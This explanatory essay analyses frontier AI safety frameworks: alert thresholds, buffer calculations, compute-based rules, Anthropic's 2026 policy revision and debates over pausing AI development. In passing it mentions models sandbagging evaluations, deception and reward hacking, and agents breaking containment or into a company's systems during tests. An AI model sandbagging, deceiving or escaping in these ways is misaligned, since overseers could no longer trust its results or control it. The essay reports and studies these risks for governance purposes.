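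According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think both reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but after further analysis Google DeepMind judged both to be below the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro also reached the alert threshold and was again judged to be below the critical level. It solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in an older set, but did not solve any of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Since later models can improve on the older set by only one challenge, any further warning will have to come from the newer set.

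Deep Think triggered Google DeepMind's alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At first the company could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level, though later analysis convinced it that the model had not. It then revised its framework to give more weight to the harm a model would likely cause in the real world. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold under the new rules, but the company kept safeguards in place.

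It is hard to say whether these were false alarms. If the first cyber alert is read as a prediction that a model would reach the critical level, it was wrong, because a later and stronger model was still below that level. But the alert means only that a model may get there before the next assessment, and no single outcome can refute that. The revision of the weapons alert is also hard to judge from outside. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that unless companies log and justify their changes, outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weakened commitment. Google DeepMind said it made the change to calibrate the alert better to real harm, but outsiders would need the underlying estimates to check this.

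Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the point where its tests would trigger action and the point where danger was thought to begin, though Anthropic later failed to test for it. Effective compute combines the amount of computing used to make a model with improvements in algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the arithmetic, the developer's effective compute has doubled even though it has bought no chips.

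The buffer has to be larger than the interval between tests. By Hastings-Woodhouse's account, OpenAI's framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Suppose a model just misses a trigger that sits a factor of six below the danger. With tests at every fourfold increase, the next test comes when only a factor of 1.5 remains. If effective compute doubles every four months, that leaves a little over two months for building safeguards. (Anthropic's policy also required tests every three months, which at that pace would leave about seven.)

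### How large the buffer has to be

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Suppose an ability doubles every d months, tests are t months apart, and safeguards take b months to build. In the worst case a model falls just short of the trigger at one test. Nobody notices that it has crossed until the next test, t months later, and the safeguards are ready b months after that. In those t + b months the ability has grown by a factor of

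2^((t + b) / d),

so the trigger has to sit at least that far below the danger. With tests every six months, six months to build safeguards and a doubling time of four months, the factor is 2³, or 8.

METR estimated in March 2025 that the length of software tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Since 2024, the doubling time had been closer to four months. The table gives the required factor for both rates, and for a faster one in case progress accelerates further.

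| Doubling time | Tests every 6 months, safeguards take 6 | Tests every month, safeguards take 6 | Tests every 6 months, safeguards take 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 | 2 | 20 |
| 4 months | 8 | 3.4 | 181 |
| 3 months | 16 | 5 | 1,024 |

Suppose the danger begins when a model can do tasks that take a person 80 hours. In the first column, the trigger should be set at about 24 hours if the ability doubles every seven months, at 10 hours if it doubles every four, and at 5 hours if it doubles every three. Overestimating the doubling time is worse than underestimating it by the same amount. If the true doubling time is four months, a guess of five months gives a buffer of 5.3 when 8 is needed, and the safeguards arrive after the danger has begun. A guess of three months only makes the trigger fire sooner than necessary.

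Only the sum of t and b matters, so a month saved on testing helps as much as a month saved on construction. Testing more often is probably easier than building faster, especially where the tests are automated, but it can't make up for safeguards that take years to build. If they take two years and the ability doubles every four months, the trigger for the 80-hour danger should be set at tasks that take less than half an hour. Almost any useful model would set off a trigger that low, so the company might as well start building now.

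The calculation only works with a measure that can meaningfully double, such as task length or effective compute. Nobody can say what score would represent an eighth of the ability shown by a score of 11 out of 12, so test scores like that can't be used. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds can draw on test results, expert assessments and other information, so the size of its buffer is partly a matter of judgement.

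Relying on a buffer also assumes that the ability grows smoothly and that a weaker form appears first. Barnett and Thiergart think both assumptions are poorly supported, and they describe two ways for a buffer to fail. The gap between the early sign and the danger may be smaller than expected, so that the model crosses it between two tests. More frequent tests would help in that case. Or the early sign and the danger may appear together, perhaps because one improvement in training produced both, and then there is no warning period however often the company tests.

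### Counting operations

The crudest of the early signs is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this before training begins with a standard rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words and parts of words it learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training corrects it. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

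The developer chooses both numbers in advance and also has to reserve the chips. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, and about 290 days to reach 10²⁶. So a regulator can learn that a large model is coming months before anyone can test it. A model also can't lower its operation count by deliberately doing badly on tests, which Barnett and Thiergart consider a danger for evaluations of more advanced systems.

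Three governments' rules have used such a count.

| Rule | Operations in training | What crossing the threshold sets off |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer tells the government about its training plans and safety measures, and shares the results of tests for dangerous abilities |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | The developer notifies the European Commission, tests the model, reduces systemic risks, reports serious incidents and secures the model |
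| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning | The developer publishes a report when it releases the model and reports critical safety incidents; one with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |

President Trump revoked the US order in January 2025. Under the European rule, a model that reaches the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training ends.

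These thresholds determine which developers have to test, report and prepare, but none requires a developer to stop. Such limited requirements suit a measurement that gives little information about any particular danger. The US order never required companies to run specific evaluations or to report that a particular capability had emerged, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes. SB 53 gives companies' own frameworks some legal weight, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

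Compute has become a weaker proxy for ability since governments chose these thresholds, partly because better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given ability. Suppose that number halves every eight months. Developers could then match a model that needs slightly more than 10²⁶ operations today with fewer than 10²⁶ almost at once, and with 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A fixed threshold would therefore miss increasingly capable models. Developers can also improve a small model by training it on a large one's answers, or let a model spend longer reasoning about each question. The operation count for the original training run doesn't properly reflect either gain.

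Better tools can have the same effect. Barnett and Thiergart cite a security test in which the model GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. Other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, without increasing the number of operations used to train it. It then exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several.

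Meanwhile, as chips get cheaper, models that are no longer remarkable cross the compute thresholds. The thresholds therefore produce both more misses and more false alarms. In ROC terms, compute has become a worse measure, and moving the threshold can't fix that.

Effective compute is a partial remedy because it accounts for better algorithms. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers it to a plain count of operations for that reason, while also recommending regular reviews of any threshold based on it. But someone has to estimate how much each algorithmic improvement is worth, and the developer has most of the information. A regulator who switched to effective compute would therefore lose much of the simplicity that made counting operations attractive. The main reason to use the plain count now is that it can identify which developers deserve attention, though it will miss some.

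### Risk indicators, incidents and trends

Older industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, have another way to act before an accident. Stelling and colleagues draw on risk management in these industries and pair two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, and a key control indicator is one for how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator has to reach its own. To use invented figures, a company might decide that once a model solves half of a set of difficult hacking tasks, its filters must stop 99% of skilled attempts to misuse it. If the filters can't do that, the company should pause.

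This if-then commitment sets a number for both the trigger and the response. Without the second number, a company can satisfy the "then" by installing a filter that hardly works. The thresholds should also include a safety margin, since dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

To set that margin, a company has to decide how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, and every company scored below 25% on defining this tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The scores reflect what companies wrote down, so a company might be more careful in practice than its framework suggests. But outsiders can't check whether an alert is early enough without knowing what level of risk it is supposed to prevent.

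Incidents can also serve as triggers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors review a company after major changes, including new releases and serious incidents, as well as through regular audits and continuous automated monitoring. Each audit would state its assumptions, and its conclusions would lapse automatically once a key assumption no longer held. This trigger depends on whether the evidence for safety still holds, so it could fire even if the model had gained no new ability, for instance if a change in its surrounding software had made an old test result irrelevant.

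Misbehaviour in ordinary use or in tests gives a different kind of warning. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests tracking how hard it is to fix problems such as deception, vulnerability to jailbreaks and reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developers wanted). If the fixes stop working as models grow, that is evidence that more powerful models will be hard to control. A buffer defined only by ability would leave out this evidence. All such signs are useful only if small failures come before large ones and people notice and report them.

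A trend can be a warning even when there has been no incident. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, argues that the latest cyber capabilities should not have come as a surprise, because they continued a trend of nearly two years. This is a good reason to tie preparation to a forecast. But policymakers and the public were caught off guard even though the trend was visible, which suggests that it is risky to put off deciding how to respond.

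### Reporting first, stopping later

Most of these proposals use more than one threshold. Hastings-Woodhouse would make technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals (perhaps quarterly), after every set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. A capability that appeared without extra compute would therefore still be reported if the tests detected it. The threshold for reporting a capability would be well below the one for a pause, and especially low while the science of evaluation remained immature.

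An early report is useful only if it reaches someone who can act. Hastings-Woodhouse's model for urgent cases is CRITIC, a US system that prioritizes messages about imminent threats to national security. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

Companies have begun to separate their thresholds in a similar way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes thresholds at which a model may need further assessment, stronger safeguards or both. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most advanced. It starts with cheap preliminary tests and uses three kinds of threshold: general capability, "pre-hazard" and hazardous capability. A small developer can put off paying for specialised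 tests until its models are good enough to need them.

Acting earlier causes more false alarms. If an ability doubles every four months, a trigger with an eightfold buffer will fire a year before the ability becomes dangerous. Every leading model released during that year will set it off, although none will have the dangerous capability. Some alarms will also concern abilities that stop improving or never lead to the feared harm.

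Advocates answer that the first response can be mild, such as a report or an extra round of tests, which the cost-loss rule would justify even if the alarm is rarely right. But a mild response may not use the extra time an early trigger provides. The buffer calculation assumes that work on the safeguards starts when the trigger fires. If the company only runs another test six months later and builds nothing in the meantime, a buffer of eight shrinks to less than three before the work begins.

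## Two cases against pre-set triggers: judge at the time, or restrict now

Setting a trigger means deciding today how to respond to a model that does not exist yet. Karnofsky argued for promises of this kind in 2024 but now thinks companies can seldom write them well. He would have a company publish its goals, report the risks it sees and judge each model when the time comes. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks that waiting for a trigger uses up the time in which governments could still slow AI development, and he wants them to start slowing it now.

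### What Anthropic gave up in February 2026

Anthropic's policy used to be the best-known if-then commitment in the industry. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause if safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic says it hoped in 2023 that the promise would push its staff to build safeguards in time and that competitors would adopt similar policies. It also hoped that once a model reached a threshold, the company would have evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too. Finally, it hoped that by the time models reached the highest thresholds, governments would be helping with safeguards that no company could manage alone.

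The first two hopes largely came true. Anthropic built classifiers that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 at what it calls a reasonable cost. Competitors, and later legislators, adopted the idea of a framework.

The other two hopes failed. Even after testing, Anthropic was unsure whether its models had crossed the thresholds, so it could make only a weak case to others, and US policy moved towards competitiveness and growth. The safeguards for the higher levels also looked unachievable. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes the top grade of security, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible". Painter (2025), then METR's policy director, had raised the same difficulty a year earlier in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*.

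Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It decided that this would defeat the purpose and rewrote the policy instead. GovAI's comparison of the old and new texts brings out these differences:

| | Before version 3.0 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause, unless a rival is passing the threshold without equivalent safeguards | No promise to pause |
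| Safeguards for much more capable models | Anthropic's own commitments, mostly undefined | Recommendations for the whole industry |
| Protection against theft by states | Required at higher levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds, the lower being the work of an entry-level remote researcher | One threshold: two years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year |
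| Promises that hold whatever rivals do | None, strictly speaking | A few, including ASL-3 protections at the chemical and biological thresholds |

In 2023 the old escape clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, in 2024, had already extended it to any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Both the old and new policies therefore let Anthropic's safeguards depend on its competitors, but the default has changed. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if others did not keep up. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. This means that if nobody moves first, Anthropic keeps the weaker safeguards instead of the strong ones it would have kept under the old default.

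Two new kinds of document are meant to make up for this. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals, rather than hard commitments, and Anthropic grades its own progress on them. One of the first goals was a largely automated way of attacking its own systems that would find more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Another was a central record of important development work, which AI could search for signs of misconduct by staff or models.

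Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones it judges to pose significantly greater risks. Each report describes what the models can do, how they might cause harm and how far the safeguards reduce the risk, and explains why Anthropic went ahead. If the reasoning relies partly on how little risk Anthropic adds to what rivals already create, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects board members. Outside review is compulsory only if a model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams and Anthropic has removed significant material from the report.

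Anthropic has kept revising the text. According to its log of changes, Anthropic explained in version 3.1, in April, that the threshold for AI research refers to the growth of AI's overall abilities, so a model that only doubled researchers' productivity would not meet it. Anthropic also stated that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2, later that month, let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for novel weapons and the rules for updates between reports, and version 3.4 followed by July. That makes five versions in about five months, after four in the previous 29 months.

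By April Anthropic had also met two of its roadmap goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is much easier than succeeding at it, so this is weak evidence that the roadmap leads Anthropic to do difficult work. Anthropic has since replaced the research goal with more detailed ones.

### Karnofsky's argument

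Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full time in January 2025, led the rewriting. He begins by arguing that a binding promise is also a forecast of what a future model will require. The promise makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if the forecast is right, but harder to do the right thing if the forecast is wrong.

A simple formula shows what this implies. Let q be the probability that the promised response will turn out to be the right one. Let G be the benefit of being held to a good promise, and H the harm of being held to a bad one. Binding is worthwhile if q × G is greater than (1 − q) × H, or in other words when

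q > H / (G + H).

The company has to be more than 50% confident if the benefit and the harm are equally large, and more than 75% confident if the harm is three times the benefit. Karnofsky thinks the harm is larger than people assume. A promise that demands a lot of work for little safety takes up the time of the employees who care most about safety. Other employees follow its wording but ignore its purpose, and some come to resent safety work in general.

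Karnofsky then describes Anthropic's work on the filters for ASL-3, which needed help from many departments that had other priorities. Engineers had to fit the filters into working products, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. He doubts that the work would have been done without a written goal that everyone knew the leadership supported, though he isn't sure the result was worth all the effort.

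The ASL-3 security target worked less well. Some employees thought it meant stopping a skilled colleague with authorised access from stealing a model, while others thought it required less. The company put much of its effort into a few measures, especially limits on how quickly data can leave its systems, and Karnofsky worries that it neglected ordinary security as a result.

The problem was worse at the next level. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and the policy seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves by then. Karnofsky saw no way to provide it without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff lost the urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work, because they could only try approaches that were unlikely to succeed or make general improvements and hope for more time. Those assessing the models also knew how much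 declaring a threshold crossed would hurt the company.

He concludes from this that useful targets are ambitious but achievable. A runner trying to beat a personal record over five kilometres will probably run faster than one trying to beat the world record. The old policy set whatever targets would make the risk low, whether or not anyone could meet them, while the roadmap starts from what staff think they can manage.

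Karnofsky thinks that if one company paused because the safeguards were out of reach, some rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity. He also expects the evidence to be too ambiguous to persuade governments, so the pause might look like a false alarm. He accepts that stopping alone could be right in some circumstances and has written privately about what they might be, but he doesn't trust himself to define them well enough for a commitment.

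The evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, and from Karnofsky, who led the change and has a financial interest in the company. Even taken at face value, it supports choosing achievable targets more than removing the penalty for missing them. The ASL-3 filters, his main example of success, were both achievable and backed by a threat of delay. Karnofsky credits the prospect of embarrassment more than the threat, but both were present until February 2026, so we can't tell from Anthropic's record which mattered more. The roadmap will be the first real test, and he says it is an open question how its power will compare with that of the old commitments.

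He also predicted that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI partially paused Astra in August 2026, then released the model 27 days after announcing the pause. That delay is too short to refute the prediction, but it suggests that a threshold can still change a company's schedule when the required safeguards are within reach.

### The replies

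GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, initially disliked the new policy but came to view it more favorably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third option, partly because they never thought a pause was likely. They also value the reports on internal models, which no other leading company provided in a structured way.

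Their concerns are substantial, though. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to remove from its reports. If it admitted in a report that the risk was unacceptable while defending a release, that would cause less alarm than a pause. GovAI argues that if the real problem is that every company has too much to lose by stopping alone, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

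The reviewers also suggest promises that would place little burden on a company, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap goals, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability. Karnofsky's objection largely doesn't apply to these. A company can promise a board vote, for example, without knowing what a future model will be like.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that announcing the change early was better than quietly breaking the promise later, but he still counts the change as a broken promise because people had relied on the original commitment. He quotes Habryka as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, like Odysseus tied to the mast. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new policy, concedes that the early text and many staff members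 made the commitments sound much firmer than they were. He includes himself among those who showed poor judgement.

Mowshowitz's most important argument is about enforcement. Nobody could sue Anthropic for breaking its policy, so the only penalty was public anger. Karnofsky treats some of that anger as a sign that people read too much into such policies. But if companies respond to anger by promising less, the penalty disappears along with the promise. In the formula, making a promise easy to revise lowers H, the harm of being stuck with a bad one, but it also lowers G, because a company can escape a good promise just as easily.

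Karnofsky expects legislators to require what companies already do. Mowshowitz also uses this point against him, arguing that a company that commits to less gives legislators less to require. But legislators can copy a practice that no company promised, so Risk Reports could still become law.

Painter, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, likes the new transparency but fears a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises too gradually to cause alarm at any one moment. For example, if an ability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 1.7 between reports three months apart and 2.8 between reports six months apart. Each report might look somewhat worse than the last, but no particular finding would oblige anyone to act.

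### A request to pause, without a published trigger

A government recently intervened much as supporters of judging at the time would recommend. On 3 December 2026, the *New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work would go to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the request came weeks before the article and that RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, remained unbroken.

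*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had raised the matter themselves, telling officials that they were advancing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether every company paused. A joint statement by OpenAI and Anthropic on 5 December did not announce a pause. The two companies said that their findings posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

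This episode is good evidence for judgement in one respect, because the NSA could respond without anyone having foreseen it. Someone writing a trigger in 2023 would have been unlikely to choose the right branch of mathematics. Anthropic's old policy had kept cyber operations under assessment without a formal threshold, and version 3.0 no longer mentioned them. The NSA could also aim at one line of research and leave the rest of each company's work alone.

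But the agency depended on the companies to come forward, and outsiders cannot check what happened next. VandeHei compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and reports that the agency has privately "rejected or pulled back" some leading models. The government has not published the evidence that would justify such a decision or the conditions for reversing it. There are good reasons to keep the details of a weakness in encryption secret, but a condition for ending the pause, such as banks and hospitals having moved to newer encryption, would reveal much less.

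Judging each case as it comes also takes time. VandeHei dates the private conversations to the summer, but Faisal describes a request made only weeks before December. If both are right, months may have passed between the companies' first warnings and the request. If someone had thought to write a trigger in advance, it could have saved some of that time.

### Restricting AI development now

Habryka agrees with Karnofsky that the old policy was unworkable, but he draws the opposite lesson. Around 2023, people worried about catastrophic risks disagreed over what to ask of governments. Some, including Habryka, wanted to tell policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast. Others thought policymakers were not ready to hear that and would more easily accept limits that applied only if models became dangerous. Habryka estimates that roughly 60% of the field's talent and money went into this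 conditional plan, especially into building tests and writing company policies. Others in the discussion thought his estimate was too high.

In his view, little came of it. The tests gave no clear answers, and the company that went furthest regretted its commitments. Advocates spent about three years on the effort when they could have been making the case for restraint directly to legislators. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic Mowshowitz quotes, adds that Anthropic and its staff used the commitments to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas replies that the aim was to get such conditions into law by showing that they worked.

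Habryka lists measures that would immediately make AI development slower or more expensive: legal liability for the harm AI causes, moratoriums on new data centres, taxes on chips, and compulsory audits. He is not asking for everything to stop overnight, and would judge each measure by how much it slows progress now and how much easier it makes slowing progress later. Two years earlier, he would have said the best time to halt was when AI reached roughly the level of ability he now expects in early 2027. But he sees no chance of a global agreement by then, so he wants to begin as soon as possible. Some researchers go further and call for an international agreement that would halt work towards superintelligence until someone can show how to build it safely.

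The buffer calculation supports his case because the response here is an agreement between governments. Suppose a treaty takes three years to negotiate and bring into force, while the length of the tasks that models can manage doubles every four months. That length grows by a factor of 2⁹, or 512, before the treaty applies. If the danger begins with tasks that take a person 80 hours, the trigger should have fired when models could manage tasks of about nine minutes. Leading models passed that point long ago, so anyone who accepts these numbers should want negotiations to start now.

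This does not mean the restrictions themselves should start now, because governments could negotiate a conditional treaty, set up inspections and leave the limits inactive until a model crossed a threshold. Habryka's position also requires that governments learn to restrain AI only by doing it, or that they will never use powers they have left idle. He did favour early pauses mainly because they would have made later ones more likely.

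A restriction that starts today also has drawbacks every day it is in force, whether or not the danger is near. Karnofsky argues that a global pause in 2023 would have prevented almost no catastrophic risk and would have denied researchers the chance to study more capable models. Habryka replies that he never thought a sudden pause could be coordinated in 2023, and that the real choice was between promoting company policies and promoting laws that slowed development.

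On 12 November 2026 a group of nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The suit requires no new law or capability threshold, but a judge would have to decide how much weight such warnings deserve without an agreed test of when they apply.

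### The conditions people might have set in 2020

A different argument for stopping now accepts the use of triggers but claims that they have already fired. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short essay, imagines three conditions that people would have set in 2020 for pausing AI development: a model behaves in a way that looks deceptive or misaligned, or pretends to share its developers' aims; a model breaks out of containment in a toy example; or models show some ability to act as agents. The essay argues that models have done all of these things or come close, so companies should pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and developers have fully put them in place. It adds that doubt about whether a model has truly met a condition does not justify continuing, because companies should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous.

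The argument is a useful check on thresholds that drift. People get used to each new ability and set the next threshold a little above it, so an ability that would have alarmed people in 2020 becomes an ordinary product feature. The second condition seems almost outdated now that AI agents have broken into a real company's systems while taking a test.

But these conditions were chosen with knowledge of which ones models had met. A critic could equally imagine conditions that someone might have set in 2020 and that no model has met, such as causing thousands of deaths. People have also learned more about AI since then. Someone in 2020 might have expected any AI agent to be dangerous, but millions of people now use agents to write software. An early condition that turns out to be a poor sign of danger should be open to change. A fairer test would use conditions that people wrote down in advance,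 and Anthropic's 2023 policy is one of the few places to look for them.

The proposal also has no practical way to end the pause. It would last until safety researchers agree, and they disagree about most things, so it could last indefinitely. Supporters who think the danger is great enough may accept that, but a ban with little chance of being lifted is a different policy from an if-then commitment.

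### The missing limit on risk

Critics familiar with risk management in other industries raised a more basic objection in 2023. In those industries, an organisation first sets a limit on risk, then looks for everything that could go wrong, estimates the risks and reduces them until they are below the limit. The US nuclear regulator, for example, wants the chance of damage to a reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 a year. In their policies, AI companies instead start with a capability and a set of safeguards. They do not say how much risk would remain with the safeguards in place, or why a model below the threshold is safe enough.

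Stelling and colleagues found that companies had done little to fix this by 2025. The omission matters most when the evidence is unclear. Under a risk limit, a developer fails if it cannot show that its risk is below the limit, even if nobody can show that the risk is above it. Anthropic's old policy applied this rule to a model's abilities, but it set no numerical limit on the risk that could remain after safeguards.

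*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, from GovAI, gives an example of such a limit, a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. According to the paper, limits on risk are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply.

No developer has a clean record long enough to show that it meets a strict limit, which is also the problem with the 0.002% limit in the proposed treaty. Nuclear engineers in the 1970s also lacked a long record of disasters, so they estimated the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Nobody can yet divide a language model into parts with known failure rates, so some of the 2023 critics would ask forecasters and specialists for estimates, such as the yearly chance that a hostile state steals a particular model.

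Supporters of restriction argue that the AI industry should stop because it can't measure its risks and so can't show that they are tolerable. For supporters of judgement, the same problem is a reason not to rely on a threshold that nobody can defend. The two sides disagree about who has to prove their case, and better tests would narrow that disagreement only if they could be used to estimate how likely a given ability is to cause harm.

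### Whether conditional limits had more support

Those who favoured triggers in 2023 expected a conditional limit to win a much broader coalition than an immediate one, since people could support it without agreeing about the danger. Karnofsky still thinks they were right. He admits there has been far less political will to slow AI than he had hoped, but he sees even less support for an immediate pause. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice all call for developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, as they had begun to do voluntarily.

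Habryka disputes this reading. He says he has never seen a workable proposal for a law that takes effect when a model fails a capability test, and he thinks politicians were attracted to direct measures. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers liable for some harms, and Senator Bernie Sanders and others have called for moratoriums on data centres. Habryka also cites the EU AI Act as support, since its duties apply to every developer of a leading model, whether or not the model has shown a dangerous capability. Karnofsky answers that laws with computing thresholds have used them to require reports, and that he has seen almost no interest in limiting the size of training runs.

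Habryka and Karnofsky are partly counting the same laws as evidence. The EU AI Act and SB 53 cover developers based on the amount of computing, as Habryka would expect, and call for those developers to produce the kind of framework that Karnofsky promoted. The European code comes closest to a conditional halt. Developers who sign it promise to proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, but they write the criteria themselves.

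## Can anyone tell when an AI capability threshold has been crossed?

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards switched on. The company could no longer show that the model was unable to help an amateur make a biological weapon, though it had not found that the model could. Many threshold decisions since then have involved the same uncertainty. This is a problem for if-then commitments, because a company that can't tell whether the "if" condition has been met doesn't know whether it must take the action it promised.

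### Safeguards without a finding

The decision began with the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that this model was far enough below the weapons threshold to be released under ordinary safeguards. But it had improved on tasks that stand in for parts of weapons work, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold. The company decided to put the stricter safeguards on its next top model even if it had not yet shown that the model needed them.

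Opus 4 then clearly beat its predecessor on some of the stand-in tasks. Some of the outside experts reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, had improved less, so Anthropic kept it under the ordinary safeguards.

On the day it released Opus 4, Anthropic was still testing whether the model needed ASL-3, and it reserved the right to return to the old safeguards if the model did not. Anthropic also observed that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine which side the model is on. The delay is therefore longest for the models about which a company most needs a quick answer.

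OpenAI did the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the agent as High in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both companies were following a rule that treats a threshold as crossed when there is doubt. The rule always leads to a decision, because a company either shows that a model is below the threshold or adds the safeguards, but it also produces an unknown number of false alarms. Anthropic could accept that in 2025 because the ASL-3 safeguards were a manageable burden. It would have been much harder to accept if the response had been a pause of several years.

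### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic calls Opus 4's position the "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly and easily. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that a given model's risk is low, but for the reasons Karnofsky gave, passing those tests isn't a strong argument that the risk is high either.

A good test can become almost useless as models improve, because more harmless models pass it. As an invented example, suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being over the threshold, and a model over the threshold would pass the quick tests 99% of the time. If only one in ten harmless models passes, a pass raises the probability that the new model is over the threshold to 71%, and a fail cuts it to 0.3%. If nine in ten harmless models pass, a pass raises the probability to only 22%. A fail would still be reassuring, but few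 models would fail.

The zone therefore depends on the tests as well as the model. A test that harmless models still failed might have made Opus 4 easy to place. The obvious candidate is the laboratory trial with a harmless stand-in that Karnofsky described in 2024.

### A trial with 153 novices

Anthropic supported what it calls an extensive wet-lab trial, one in which people handle real cells and chemicals. It does not name the trial, but the description fits *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic employees helped design and run that study, and the Frontier Model Forum helped fund it.

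Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

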